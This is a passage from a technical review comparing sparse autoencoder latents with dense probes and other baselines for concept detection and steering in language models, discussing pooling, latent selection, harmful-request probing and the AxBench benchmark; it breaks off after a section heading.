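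On toxic text, the binarised SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). The last-token probes scored 0.80 to 0.85, and probes on a small selection of latents scored 0.75 to 0.80. The order was the same with as little as a tenth of the training data.

The advantage depends partly on whether one compares peak or average scores. Gallifant and colleagues compared methods across several layers and across transfers from one language to another. The full binarised code had the highest peak scores, but its scores varied a lot. The small selections of latents had a higher average score and varied less.

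The SAE probe differs from the dense probe in at least three ways. It uses all tokens, while the dense probe uses one. It has between 16,000 and 131,000 inputs, compared with a few thousand. It also applies a threshold to every input, which lets it capture patterns that a linear probe on raw activations can't. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. A dense probe with mean-pooling or attention-pooling would have been a simple check of the effect of using more tokens.

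When Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their pooling experiment with latents binarised at the same threshold, the probes did worse. This counts against binarisation as a general improvement, but it is not a full replication, because they binarised the maximum of each latent, while Gallifant and colleagues binarised the sum. If a latent has an activation of 0.3 on each of four tokens, its sum of 1.2 passes the threshold but its maximum of 0.3 doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues also used 128 latents instead of the full dictionary, and binarising can hurt a probe more when it has few inputs. Gallifant and colleagues also found that binarising could lower the score when they first restricted each token to its 20 or 50 strongest latents.

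Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to the weak single-token baseline, because both studies examine pooling. They argue that researchers would have to match the model, the data, the selection of latents and the classifier to attribute the difference to one cause. In one comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues pooled only the SAE side, much as Gallifant and colleagues did, and the SAE probes won on just 9 of 46 datasets. An unfair baseline was not enough to put SAEs ahead there, so something else must differ between the studies. Gallifant and colleagues mention the task and the selection of latents as possible reasons.

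### Which tasks need pooling?

The choice of task is a plausible explanation, because the effect of pooling varied enormously between the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. These AUCs are from the SAE with an L0 of 408:

| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tweet happy? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is a text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
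| Is a New York place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is the answer to a physics question right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |

A single word can show that a tweet is happy or hateful, and that word may come well before the end. Max-pooling can pick up the word anywhere in the tweet. On hate speech, which resembles the toxic text studied by Gallifant and colleagues, pooling raises the SAE probe from well below the last-token baseline to well above it, but the attention-pooled baseline does better still. If the same holds for their data, much of the SAE advantage they found on toxic text would disappear against a pooled baseline.

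The physics and sentence-pair tasks are different because no single word determines the label. The model can judge whether an answer is right only after it has read both the question and the answer. Taking the maximum over all tokens mixes the late latents that may reflect this judgement with all the latents that were active earlier, and the SAE probe gets worse. A test made up mostly of such tasks would make last-token probing look like the right choice for both SAE probes and baseline probes.

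Pooling also matters less when the model gathers the relevant information at one token. In their harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling did only slightly better than probing at the special token that marks the end of the user's turn. They attribute this to the model collecting information about the request's harmfulness at that token. This would make sense, since the model is about to reply and has to take the whole request into account.

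They suggest that this may explain the difference from the Anthropic result, where pooling gave SAE probes an advantage. Both teams wanted to detect dangerous requests, so pooling can have different effects even when the topic is similar. Smith and colleagues also expect that attention-based probes would do well on their task, but the ordinary dense probe was already nearly perfect there. It is therefore hard to attribute their negative result for SAEs to a failure to pool, though that objection applies much more strongly to last-token results on tweets.

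## How many latents may the probe use, and how are they chosen?

A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B uses all 3,584 numbers in an activation. An SAE probe usually uses far fewer inputs, because the researcher limits it to k latents. This limit can lower an SAE's score even when the SAE has kept all the relevant information, so it matters why researchers impose the limit and how they choose the k latents.

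### Why researchers limit k

Kantamneni and colleagues expected a small number of latents to encode each concept. They used k = 16 to make the probes easy to interpret and perhaps reduce overfitting, and k = 128 for performance. A person can read sixteen latent descriptions in a few minutes but can't interpret 3,584 weights on raw coordinates.

One of their case studies supports the idea that a small probe overfits less. It used CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled for grammaticality. Many of the labels seem to be wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. The researchers compared three classifiers fitted to the original labels: a dense probe, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text. The single latent, which has little capacity to fit wrong labels, agreed with the vote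 most often on the sentences that seemed mislabeled, followed by the SAE probe and then the dense probe.

But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set. If the single latent was ahead on the mislabelled quarter, it must have been behind on the other three quarters by about a third as much. Testing only on the mislabelled examples also favours any classifier that has learned the labels badly, since even random guessing would get half of them right.

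Limiting a probe to a few latents doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, either. In the same study, one latent was the best single classifier for four datasets, with an AUC of at least 0.988 on each. The task in one dataset is to identify short texts, and in each of the other three it is to identify news stories from a particular category. The latent can't represent three different news categories, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it separates the texts by length. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, so a person reading it would learn nothing about length or news.

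### Choosing the latents

The simplest rule ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between the classes, and keeps the k with the largest values of

$$\left| \text{mean}(z_i^+) - \text{mean}(z_i^-) \right|$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the activations of latent $i$ on positive and negative training examples. This is fast even with a million latents, but it has two weaknesses.

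Choosing latents by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative texts favours latents with large activations. Suppose latent P has an activation of 20 on 5% of the positive texts, latent Q has an activation of 0.8 on all of them, and neither is active on any negative text. The differences in mean activation are 1.0 for P and 0.8 for Q, so a probe limited to one latent uses P and has an AUC of 0.525. With Q, its AUC would have been 1.

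The rule also ignores overlap between latents. Suppose three latents, R, S and T, have an activation of 1 whenever they are active, and again are never active on negative texts. R is active on 60% of the positives, S on 55%, all of which R also covers, and T on the 40% that R misses. With k = 2, the rule picks R and S, which together find 60% of the positives and give an AUC of 0.80, while R and T would find all of the positives.

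L1 regression deals with overlap better, because it considers the latents together. It fits a logistic regression on all the candidates while minimising

$$\text{prediction loss} + \gamma \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of latent $i$. The penalty pushes weights to exactly zero unless the latent improves the predictions enough to pay for itself. Once R is in the probe, S adds nothing and T adds a lot. The researcher adjusts $\gamma$ until about k latents remain, then fits a new regression on those latents without the penalty, because the penalty also shrinks the weights that survive.

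Kantamneni and colleagues combine the two ideas in a different order. They choose k latents by mean difference and then apply an L1 penalty, so the finished probe may use fewer than k. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a third rule, which would choose Q over P. It picks the latents with the highest mutual information, which measures how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label.

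In their harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues selected latents both by mean difference and by L1 regression with refitting, with generally similar results. This is some evidence that the SAE probes didn't lose because of a poor selection rule, although it comes from a single task.

### What a small k can cost

Even a perfect rule for choosing latents can't capture the whole concept if the concept needs more latents than the probe may use. Suppose a wide dictionary splits a concept across 40 latents, each active on a separate 2.5% of the positive texts and on no negative texts. A probe that uses 16 of them detects 40% of the positives and ranks those above every negative. The other 60% tie with the negatives, so the AUC is 0.40 + 0.60/2 = 0.70.

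| k | Positives found | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 32 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 40 or more | 100% | 1.00 |

With enough labels, a dense probe could learn the sum of the 40 directions and find every positive. In this example, the SAE's latents capture the whole concept, and the SAE probe misses positives only because of the limit on how many latents it may use.

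Scarce data makes the problem worse. With 32 positive training examples, the chance that a given latent is active on none of them is 0.975³², or about 44%. So around 18 of the 40 latents would look irrelevant in training, and no selection rule could find them. Even with k = 128, the expected AUC would be at most about 0.78. A few meaningful latents were supposed to help most when data is scarce, but they would do so only if one or two latents were dedicated to the concept.

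On real data, Kantamneni and colleagues found that test AUC rose at almost every step on almost all datasets as they repeatedly doubled k, the number of latents, from 1 to 512. On most datasets the rise was fairly smooth, as in the table, which suggests that many latents each held a little of the evidence. On some, AUC jumped at a particular k, which could mean that an important latent ranked low by mean difference, as Q did behind P.

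The plots show no averages, but probes that use a few latents can do much better than probes that use one. When Smith and colleagues probed for harmful intent, single latents did much worse than the dense probe, while probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar prompts. An SAE can therefore look much worse in a study that reports only one-latent probes than in one that allows a few more latents.

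The quiver test used only k = 16 and k = 128, although the AUC was usually still rising at k = 512. Stopping at 128 favoured the baselines, but probably only slightly, because the AUC does not change suddenly beyond that point on most datasets. Raising k further would make the probe progressively harder to read, and readability was the reason for using latents.

### The harmful-intent study

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data, because they thought a small k would be an advantage there. A dense probe can learn every minor cue that happens to separate the training examples. A probe with a few good latents should have to rely on the main concepts, so it should do better when the minor cues change.

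Their study, published in March 2025, used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The OOD test drew on other collections. The researchers also disguised some requests. They added text meant to get the model to comply with harmful ones, and turned others into harmless tasks that quote something harmful, such as counting its words. The training set and the OOD test used different disguises, and where the disguises varied in strength, the weaker ones went into training. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test.

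The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the OOD test. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training set, though fine-tuning the SAE on conversations helped. With k between 2 and 50, the SAE probes did nearly as well as the dense probe on in-distribution prompts. In the detailed results, this took about five latents, but the team reports in its summary that fitting the training set took about 20. On the OOD test, the SAE probes were still clearly worse than the dense probe.

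The prediction failed where it should have held. The SAE probes could learn the task, but they fell behind when the prompts changed. The limit on k may have contributed, since the team tried no value above 50. But a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction also fell short on the OOD test, so a higher limit probably would not have closed the gap.

### A baseline with no room above it

The dense probe scored about 0.999, so even a perfect SAE probe could have beaten it by only 0.001. The experiment could show that SAE probes were worse or equally good, but could hardly have shown that they were better. It therefore provides little evidence of how often SAE probes would outperform dense probes on tasks where dense probes perform poorly.

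The ceiling doesn't explain why the SAE probes fell short of the baseline, because they could still have matched it. Smith and colleagues would have counted even a close result as a good sign if the SAE had worked in a substantially different way from the baseline, but the few-latent probes came close only on familiar prompts.

The dense probe's near-perfect score surprised the team. A follow-up could remove this ceiling effect by cutting the training set from 4,046 examples to a few dozen. The dense probe would then presumably make more mistakes, so an SAE probe that needed fewer labels could outperform it.

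Some of the 113 datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues have the same problem. In 21 of them, the task is to detect whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card". Logistic regression on the last token scored at least 0.998 on each of the seven included in their pooling experiment. In a broad collection, such datasets only dilute a possible gain. If SAEs added 0.01 on each of the other 92 datasets and nothing on these 21, the average gain would still be 0.008.

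However, single latents also detect phrases well. The living-room latent alone had an AUC of 0.999. Dense probes thus tend to have already solved the tasks that suit individual latents, so it is hard to find a fair test that a one-latent probe could win.

### Who benefits when someone cleans the data?

The question-mark cue that Smith and colleagues removed from their data also matters for choosing latents, because the latent for it was among the best at separating Alpaca from HarmBench. They also found and removed formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

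If the cues had stayed in the data, the dense probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on the OOD test. The SAE probe would have been at risk too, because selecting latents by mean difference would have ranked the question-mark latent near the top. Leaving the cues in would have favoured SAEs only if someone had then read the chosen latents and removed the suspicious ones.

That procedure is called pruning, and a dense probe has no direct equivalent because no single weight in it represents question marks. Cleaning the data gave the dense probe the benefit of pruning without anyone having to interpret anything. To measure how much readable latents help a practitioner, one could train both probes on the original data, let a person prune the SAE probe, and allow the same amount of time to find faults with the dense probe.

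### Does pruning work?

When Kantamneni and colleagues pruned their eight-latent probes on three out-of-distribution tasks, they had a language model rank the latents by relevance and instructed it to put latents lower if they would be misleading after the change in the texts. This gave the SAE probes advance information about the test that the dense probe couldn't use.

These are the eight latents for the living-room task, where the OOD test consisted of French translations:

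| Rank | Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions for tourists | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms for computers and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
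| 8 | Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The seventh latent is a good candidate for pruning. Its description has nothing to do with living rooms, and although it was the second-best classifier in English, it was worse than chance in French. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the French AUC by 0.024, from about 0.62. Keeping any other single latent couldn't have done much better, since the highest French score in the table is 0.65.

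Pruning also helped on a second task. On the third, predicting whether a historical figure was a politician, the score changed by 0.077, presumably a decrease. The researchers call it an increase in the main text, but they count the case as a failure in the appendix and conclude that the task needs all eight latents.

Pruning can remove bad latents without adding good ones. It also becomes more work when k is raised to cover more of a concept. Going from k = 8 to k = 128 means checking sixteen times as many descriptions, some of which will be wrong.

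### Should the rival have a limit too?

Whether it is fair to compare a probe that uses 16 latents with a dense probe that uses 3,584 inputs depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to catch harmful requests has no reason to restrict the dense probe. A laboratory that needs to interpret its classifier can't use a dense probe, however well it scores. A test of whether an SAE organises information better than other methods should compare the SAE probe with one that uses an equally small number of units from another source.

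The number of inputs is also a poor measure of simplicity. A dense probe gives weight to thousands of coordinates, but together those weights define a single direction in activation space. A 16-latent probe uses 16 directions that the SAE found without labels, then needs labels to select and weight them. The main difference between the two probes is that only the dense probe is free to choose any direction.

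The simplest baseline with the same limit on inputs is a probe on k raw coordinates of the activation. SAEBench includes this comparison for one, two and five inputs, and the SAE in *AdaptiveK* (2025) consistently beat the raw coordinates. But raw coordinates are a weak baseline. Suppose a concept separates two classes by four standard deviations along one direction, and that direction is spread evenly over the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. If the noise is the same in every direction, each coordinate separates the classes by 4/√2304, or 0.083 standard deviations. The best single coordinate would have an AUC of about 0.52, while the direction itself would have 0.998. Beating raw coordinates shows that an SAE has found better axes than the model's arbitrary coordinate axes.

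Principal components are less arbitrary, since they follow the directions in which activations vary most. The PCA regression in the quiver test used between 1 and 100 of them, so Kantamneni and colleagues included a kind of restricted baseline. But it took the components in order of variance, without using labels to pick the relevant ones. It would leave out a concept along a direction with little variance, while an SAE probe could pick the latent for that concept from anywhere in the dictionary.

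*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares several competing methods under the same limit and selection rule. Its own method is independent component analysis (ICA), which long predates language models. ICA rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions along which the scores are as far as possible from a bell curve. A score that is 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 1, and a bell curve with that standard deviation would practically never produce a 10. Directions that respond to one specific thing should therefore stand out, without any training for sparse reconstruction.

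They tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B on SAEBench's probing tasks, at two layers each. For each method, the probe used the k components that best separated the classes in the training data. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs, and it consistently beat both principal components and ITDA, which also builds a dictionary with little compute. Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries also scored below ICA.

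ICA's smaller pool of candidates makes this result more impressive. The random-encoder experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed that using labels to choose latents can turn up useful ones even among random latents, if there are enough of them. ICA can't produce more directions than an activation has dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, that gives at most 4,608 candidates, counting the two sides of each direction separately, while the SAE has about 16,000 latents. Liu and Han also fitted each ICA on a million activations, whereas each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least four billion. However, they put much effort into making ICA work well and used the SAEs as released.

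Two methods can reach similar accuracy at the same k even when their units mean different things. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares an SAE with principal components on a physics model. One component mixed the quality of the recorded signals with their brightness, while the SAE had separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity. A dense probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for predicting them.

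### Neurons as the restricted rival

The language model's own neurons are another source of ready-made units. They are the internal units of the MLP, a small network in each layer. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether neurons are worse for probing than transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder also has a sparse code, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE reconstructs the same activation it receives.

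To make the neurons comparable to the transcoder, the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. They also counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. On the 113 tasks, the neurons matched or beat the transcoder in all eight cases, which covered models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The result may not hold for SAEs on the residual stream, but it shows that a learned dictionary can lose to a baseline that is no less constrained.

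The transcoders consistently won on one kind of task, detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 phrases from web text. The transcoders won again, but the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, which looks almost as good.

Then they checked what the chosen units respond to by looking at the text that activated each one most strongly. The transcoder's unit was active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, while the figure for the neurons was close to zero. A neuron that responds to furniture could separate sentences about living rooms from random sentences without representing the phrase, so a high AUC doesn't show that a unit represents the phrase. Using the same k for both probes makes the comparison fairer, but finding out whether a unit represents the concept also requires looking at where else it is active.

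## Do both sides get the same labels, in concept detection and in steering?

An SAE probe uses labelled examples to choose its latents, so in the probing studies both sides learn from the same labels. But people often use SAEs without labels, by searching a site such as Neuronpedia for a concept and taking the latent whose description fits. These descriptions are machine-written and may be wrong. For example, a latent for places in Italy was described as being about names of researchers, so someone who wanted to detect researchers might have picked it.

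Difference in means doesn't have this problem, because its direction comes directly from examples of the concept. A study that compares this method with an SAE latent chosen by its description therefore tests the description as well as the SAE. The best-known study of this kind is AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

### How AxBench builds its tasks

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept is therefore a description of a latent, and that latent represents SAEs in the test.

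Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. The other half are Gemma's answers to instructions that don't ask for the concept. The roughly 72 test examples per concept also include hard negatives, in which a related word has another meaning. For the concept of drinking places, a hard negative might mention a metal bar.

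Taking concepts from the SAE's own list helps the SAE, since a concept from elsewhere might have no matching latent. But it also hurts the SAE when a description in the list is wrong, because the baselines still learn the concept described, while the latent is tested on a concept it doesn't represent.

The table gives average scores over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

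| Method | What it learns from | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's name | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Positive examples | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | Positive examples | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Positive examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | The description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
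| SAE latent chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | The examples without their labels | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Positive examples | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.914 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, while LoReFT trains an edit to its activations. A supervised steering vector is a direction trained to make the positive responses more likely. ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper, trains one direction both to make those responses more likely and to recognise the concept. PCA and LAT only find a main direction of variation, PCA among the positive examples and LAT among the differences between random pairs.

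### In detection, labels explain most of the gap

Excluding prompting, the detection scores fall into two groups. Methods trained to find the concept have scores of at least 0.91, while PCA, LAT and the SAE latent chosen by its description have scores between 0.65 and 0.71. The SAE joins the upper group when Wu and colleagues use the labelled training examples to choose the latent with the highest AUC. Its average score rises from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to difference in means.

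If latents with correct descriptions scored 0.917 and those with wrong descriptions scored 0.5, an average of 0.695 would mean that about 47% of the descriptions were correct. The real figure could be higher, because descriptions can be partly right, and because choosing the best of thousands of latents raises the score even if every description is correct. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and to miss more abstract concepts.

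GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognising the writer rather than the concept. The word-count baseline scored 0.914, and Wu and colleagues say that it takes advantage of statistical biases in machine-written text. Every method that learned from the labelled examples, including the SAE variant, could pick up this cue, but a latent chosen by its description couldn't. The hard negatives limit this advantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

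The paper describes pooling in two ways. In one place a text's score is its highest token score, and in another it is the average. This choice may also have affected the SAE's score, since averaging over tokens hurt the SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues.

Whether the difference in labels is unfair depends on which labels a practitioner would have. GPT-4o-mini needed only the concept's name to write the positive examples, and each example cost less than $0.00006, so a full training set costs less than one cent. Anyone who can name a concept can therefore afford the labels, whichever method they use. A practitioner has little reason to rely on a latent's description when labeled examples would find a much better latent, so the fairer detection score for the SAE is 0.917, which is still 0.025 below difference in means.

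### How AxBench scores steering

In the steering test, each method tries to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten instructions. A language model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. The ordinary averages would be 1.67 and 1.33, so the harmonic mean punishes a complete failure on one rating much more heavily.

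Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring and published some of the answers. Asked to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but its overall score was 0 because it ignored the question.

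This rule makes the steering strength very important. If the steering is too weak, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too strong, the model ignores the instruction or repeats itself. Either failure can reduce the score to 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. All the steering methods therefore got equal tuning, although five instructions are few to base the choice on.

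### Labels alone don't fix steering

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE's latent greatly improved its detection score but not its steering score, which was 0.157 with labels and 0.165 with descriptions. This mismatch isn't limited to SAEs, since the linear probe had one of the best detection scores (0.940) and one of the worst steering scores (0.098).

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain how a direction can be good for detection and bad for steering. A detection score depends on how activations and labels vary together in ordinary texts. The effect of steering depends on what the later layers do when someone moves the activation. For a small edit $\Delta$ to an activation $h$, the change in an output $F$ is about

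$$\Delta \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. The edit may move the activation in a way that ordinary texts never do, and then labels on those texts can't determine its effect.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changes this probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing the results, but they also report a systematic test on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among single latents that had some effect when switched off, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and linear probes did so in 17 to 35%. The probes can score below 50% because a probe that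 uses only the last token predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there.

The SAE variant in AxBench used the labels to choose the feature that best detected each concept. That is sensible for detection, but it is only a guess that the same feature will steer well. Difference in means uses the labels in a similar way. In steering, it scored 0.12 to 0.13 higher than the SAE at the earlier layer of each model, but only 0.02 to 0.03 higher at the later one. Prompting and fine-tuning were much further ahead.

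### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied to AxBench with a way to choose latents for steering that needs no labelled examples. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when it goes straight to the model's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities. Then they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. The output score is the resulting increase in

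$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A latent gets a high score if turning it up makes the model much more likely to produce one of its own tokens.

Latents in the first half of a model tended to reflect the input, and those in the last third tended to affect the output. For example, a latent at layer 8 of one model was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up did nothing at first and then made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 promoted the word "hair" and had an output score of 0.808. When it was turned up to a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

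Arad and colleagues then ran their SAE steering on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B. They took the baselines' scores from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
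| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the strictest filter, the SAE beats difference in means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But much of the total improvement over the original result came before any filtering. The new run with all latents accounts for 75% of it at layer 31 and 29% at layer 20. One possible cause is that the two teams set the steering strength differently. AxBench scales it by the chosen latent's highest recorded activation, while Arad and colleagues scale it by the activation of whichever latent is most active on the prompt.

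The filter also removes concepts from the SAE average, while the baselines' averages still include all 500. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SAE steering scores 0.6 on 40% of the concepts and 0.1 on the rest, for an average of 0.30. Removing the weak latents raises the average to 0.6, even though steering hasn't improved for any concept. A fair comparison would score every method on only the concepts that pass the filter, or count a rejected latent as a failure. The filter is still useful to practitioners because it identifies latents that are unlikely to work before they are used, but it doesn't supply better latents for those concepts.

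### Are better descriptions enough?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better, using 90 SAEs from five families, on three models and at six levels of sparsity. It measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The steering scores followed AxBench's method, with 100 concepts per SAE.

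The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for the least sparse. These are averages over whole SAEs, so they can't show whether a good description makes an individual latent more useful. But they suggest that better descriptions would solve only part of the steering problem.

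Wang and colleagues propose another way to choose latents. They turn a latent up, measure the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and favour latents that cause large changes in either direction.

| Latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

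The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but these averages imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The reported figure is a difference in percentage points. Averaged over the three models, the paper's method improves on unselected latents by 127.6% and the output score improves on them by 75.1%. The selection also leaves out concepts, as Arad and colleagues' filter does. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so luck may account for part of the gain.

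After this selection of latents that steer well, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and how well it steers fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

AxBench may also handicap SAEs by using only one latent per concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores doesn't give the best steering. Latents whose directions are close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, which could happen if the SAE had split one concept among them. If so, steering with several of them might work better than steering with one.

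### A reply that uses human labels

Jørgensen and Hansen went further than the other replies by replacing the machine-written descriptions with human labels. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers looked for latents that are active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag but rarely active in other posts. They measured the fit with a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is. They then dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

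They steered the chat version of Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, using very sparse SAEs with an L0 of about 10. For each latent, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and they chose the strength using different instructions from those used for scoring. On several of the 11 sites, the steering scores were close to LoRA's scores of about 0.6 in AxBench. Prompting still scored clearly higher overall, but the latents nearly matched it on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap came from lower ratings for following the instruction and writing fluently.

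Jørgensen and Hansen set the strength separately for each latent and write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for every concept. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as poorly as the SAEs in AxBench, so the change of layer and the finer search for the strength probably don't explain much of the improvement. Choosing and labelling the latents better seems to matter more, which is also Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation. Their selected latents steered better than random ones even with the Neuronpedia descriptions. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

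This comparison is also biased, but in favour of SAEs. The pipeline selects the concepts it is scored on, keeping only those for which it has found a well-matched latent. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts, without such a filter and at other layers. The Stack Exchange concepts also seem easier, because prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen think the model may understand the simpler labels better. LoRA and difference in means might have gained just as much from training on the same tagged posts, but the researchers did not test this.

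The result probably isn't due to overfitting, because the researchers tuned their method on layer 32 and seven of the sites and held out layer 17 and the other four sites for testing. However, they couldn't steer another model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with its public SAEs. The study is good evidence that some SAE latents steer much better than AxBench's average, but it doesn't establish that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts.

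It also raises a doubt about the ratings. One latent, labelled "training", made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and the judge gave this 0 for the concept. Another, labelled "spain", produced code with a comment in Spanish and also got 0. A latent can score 0 because it represents a slightly different concept from its label, while a prompt tells the model exactly which word to write about. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, which was a language model, but the researchers found no clear sign that it favoured one method.

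### The same labels and the same formula

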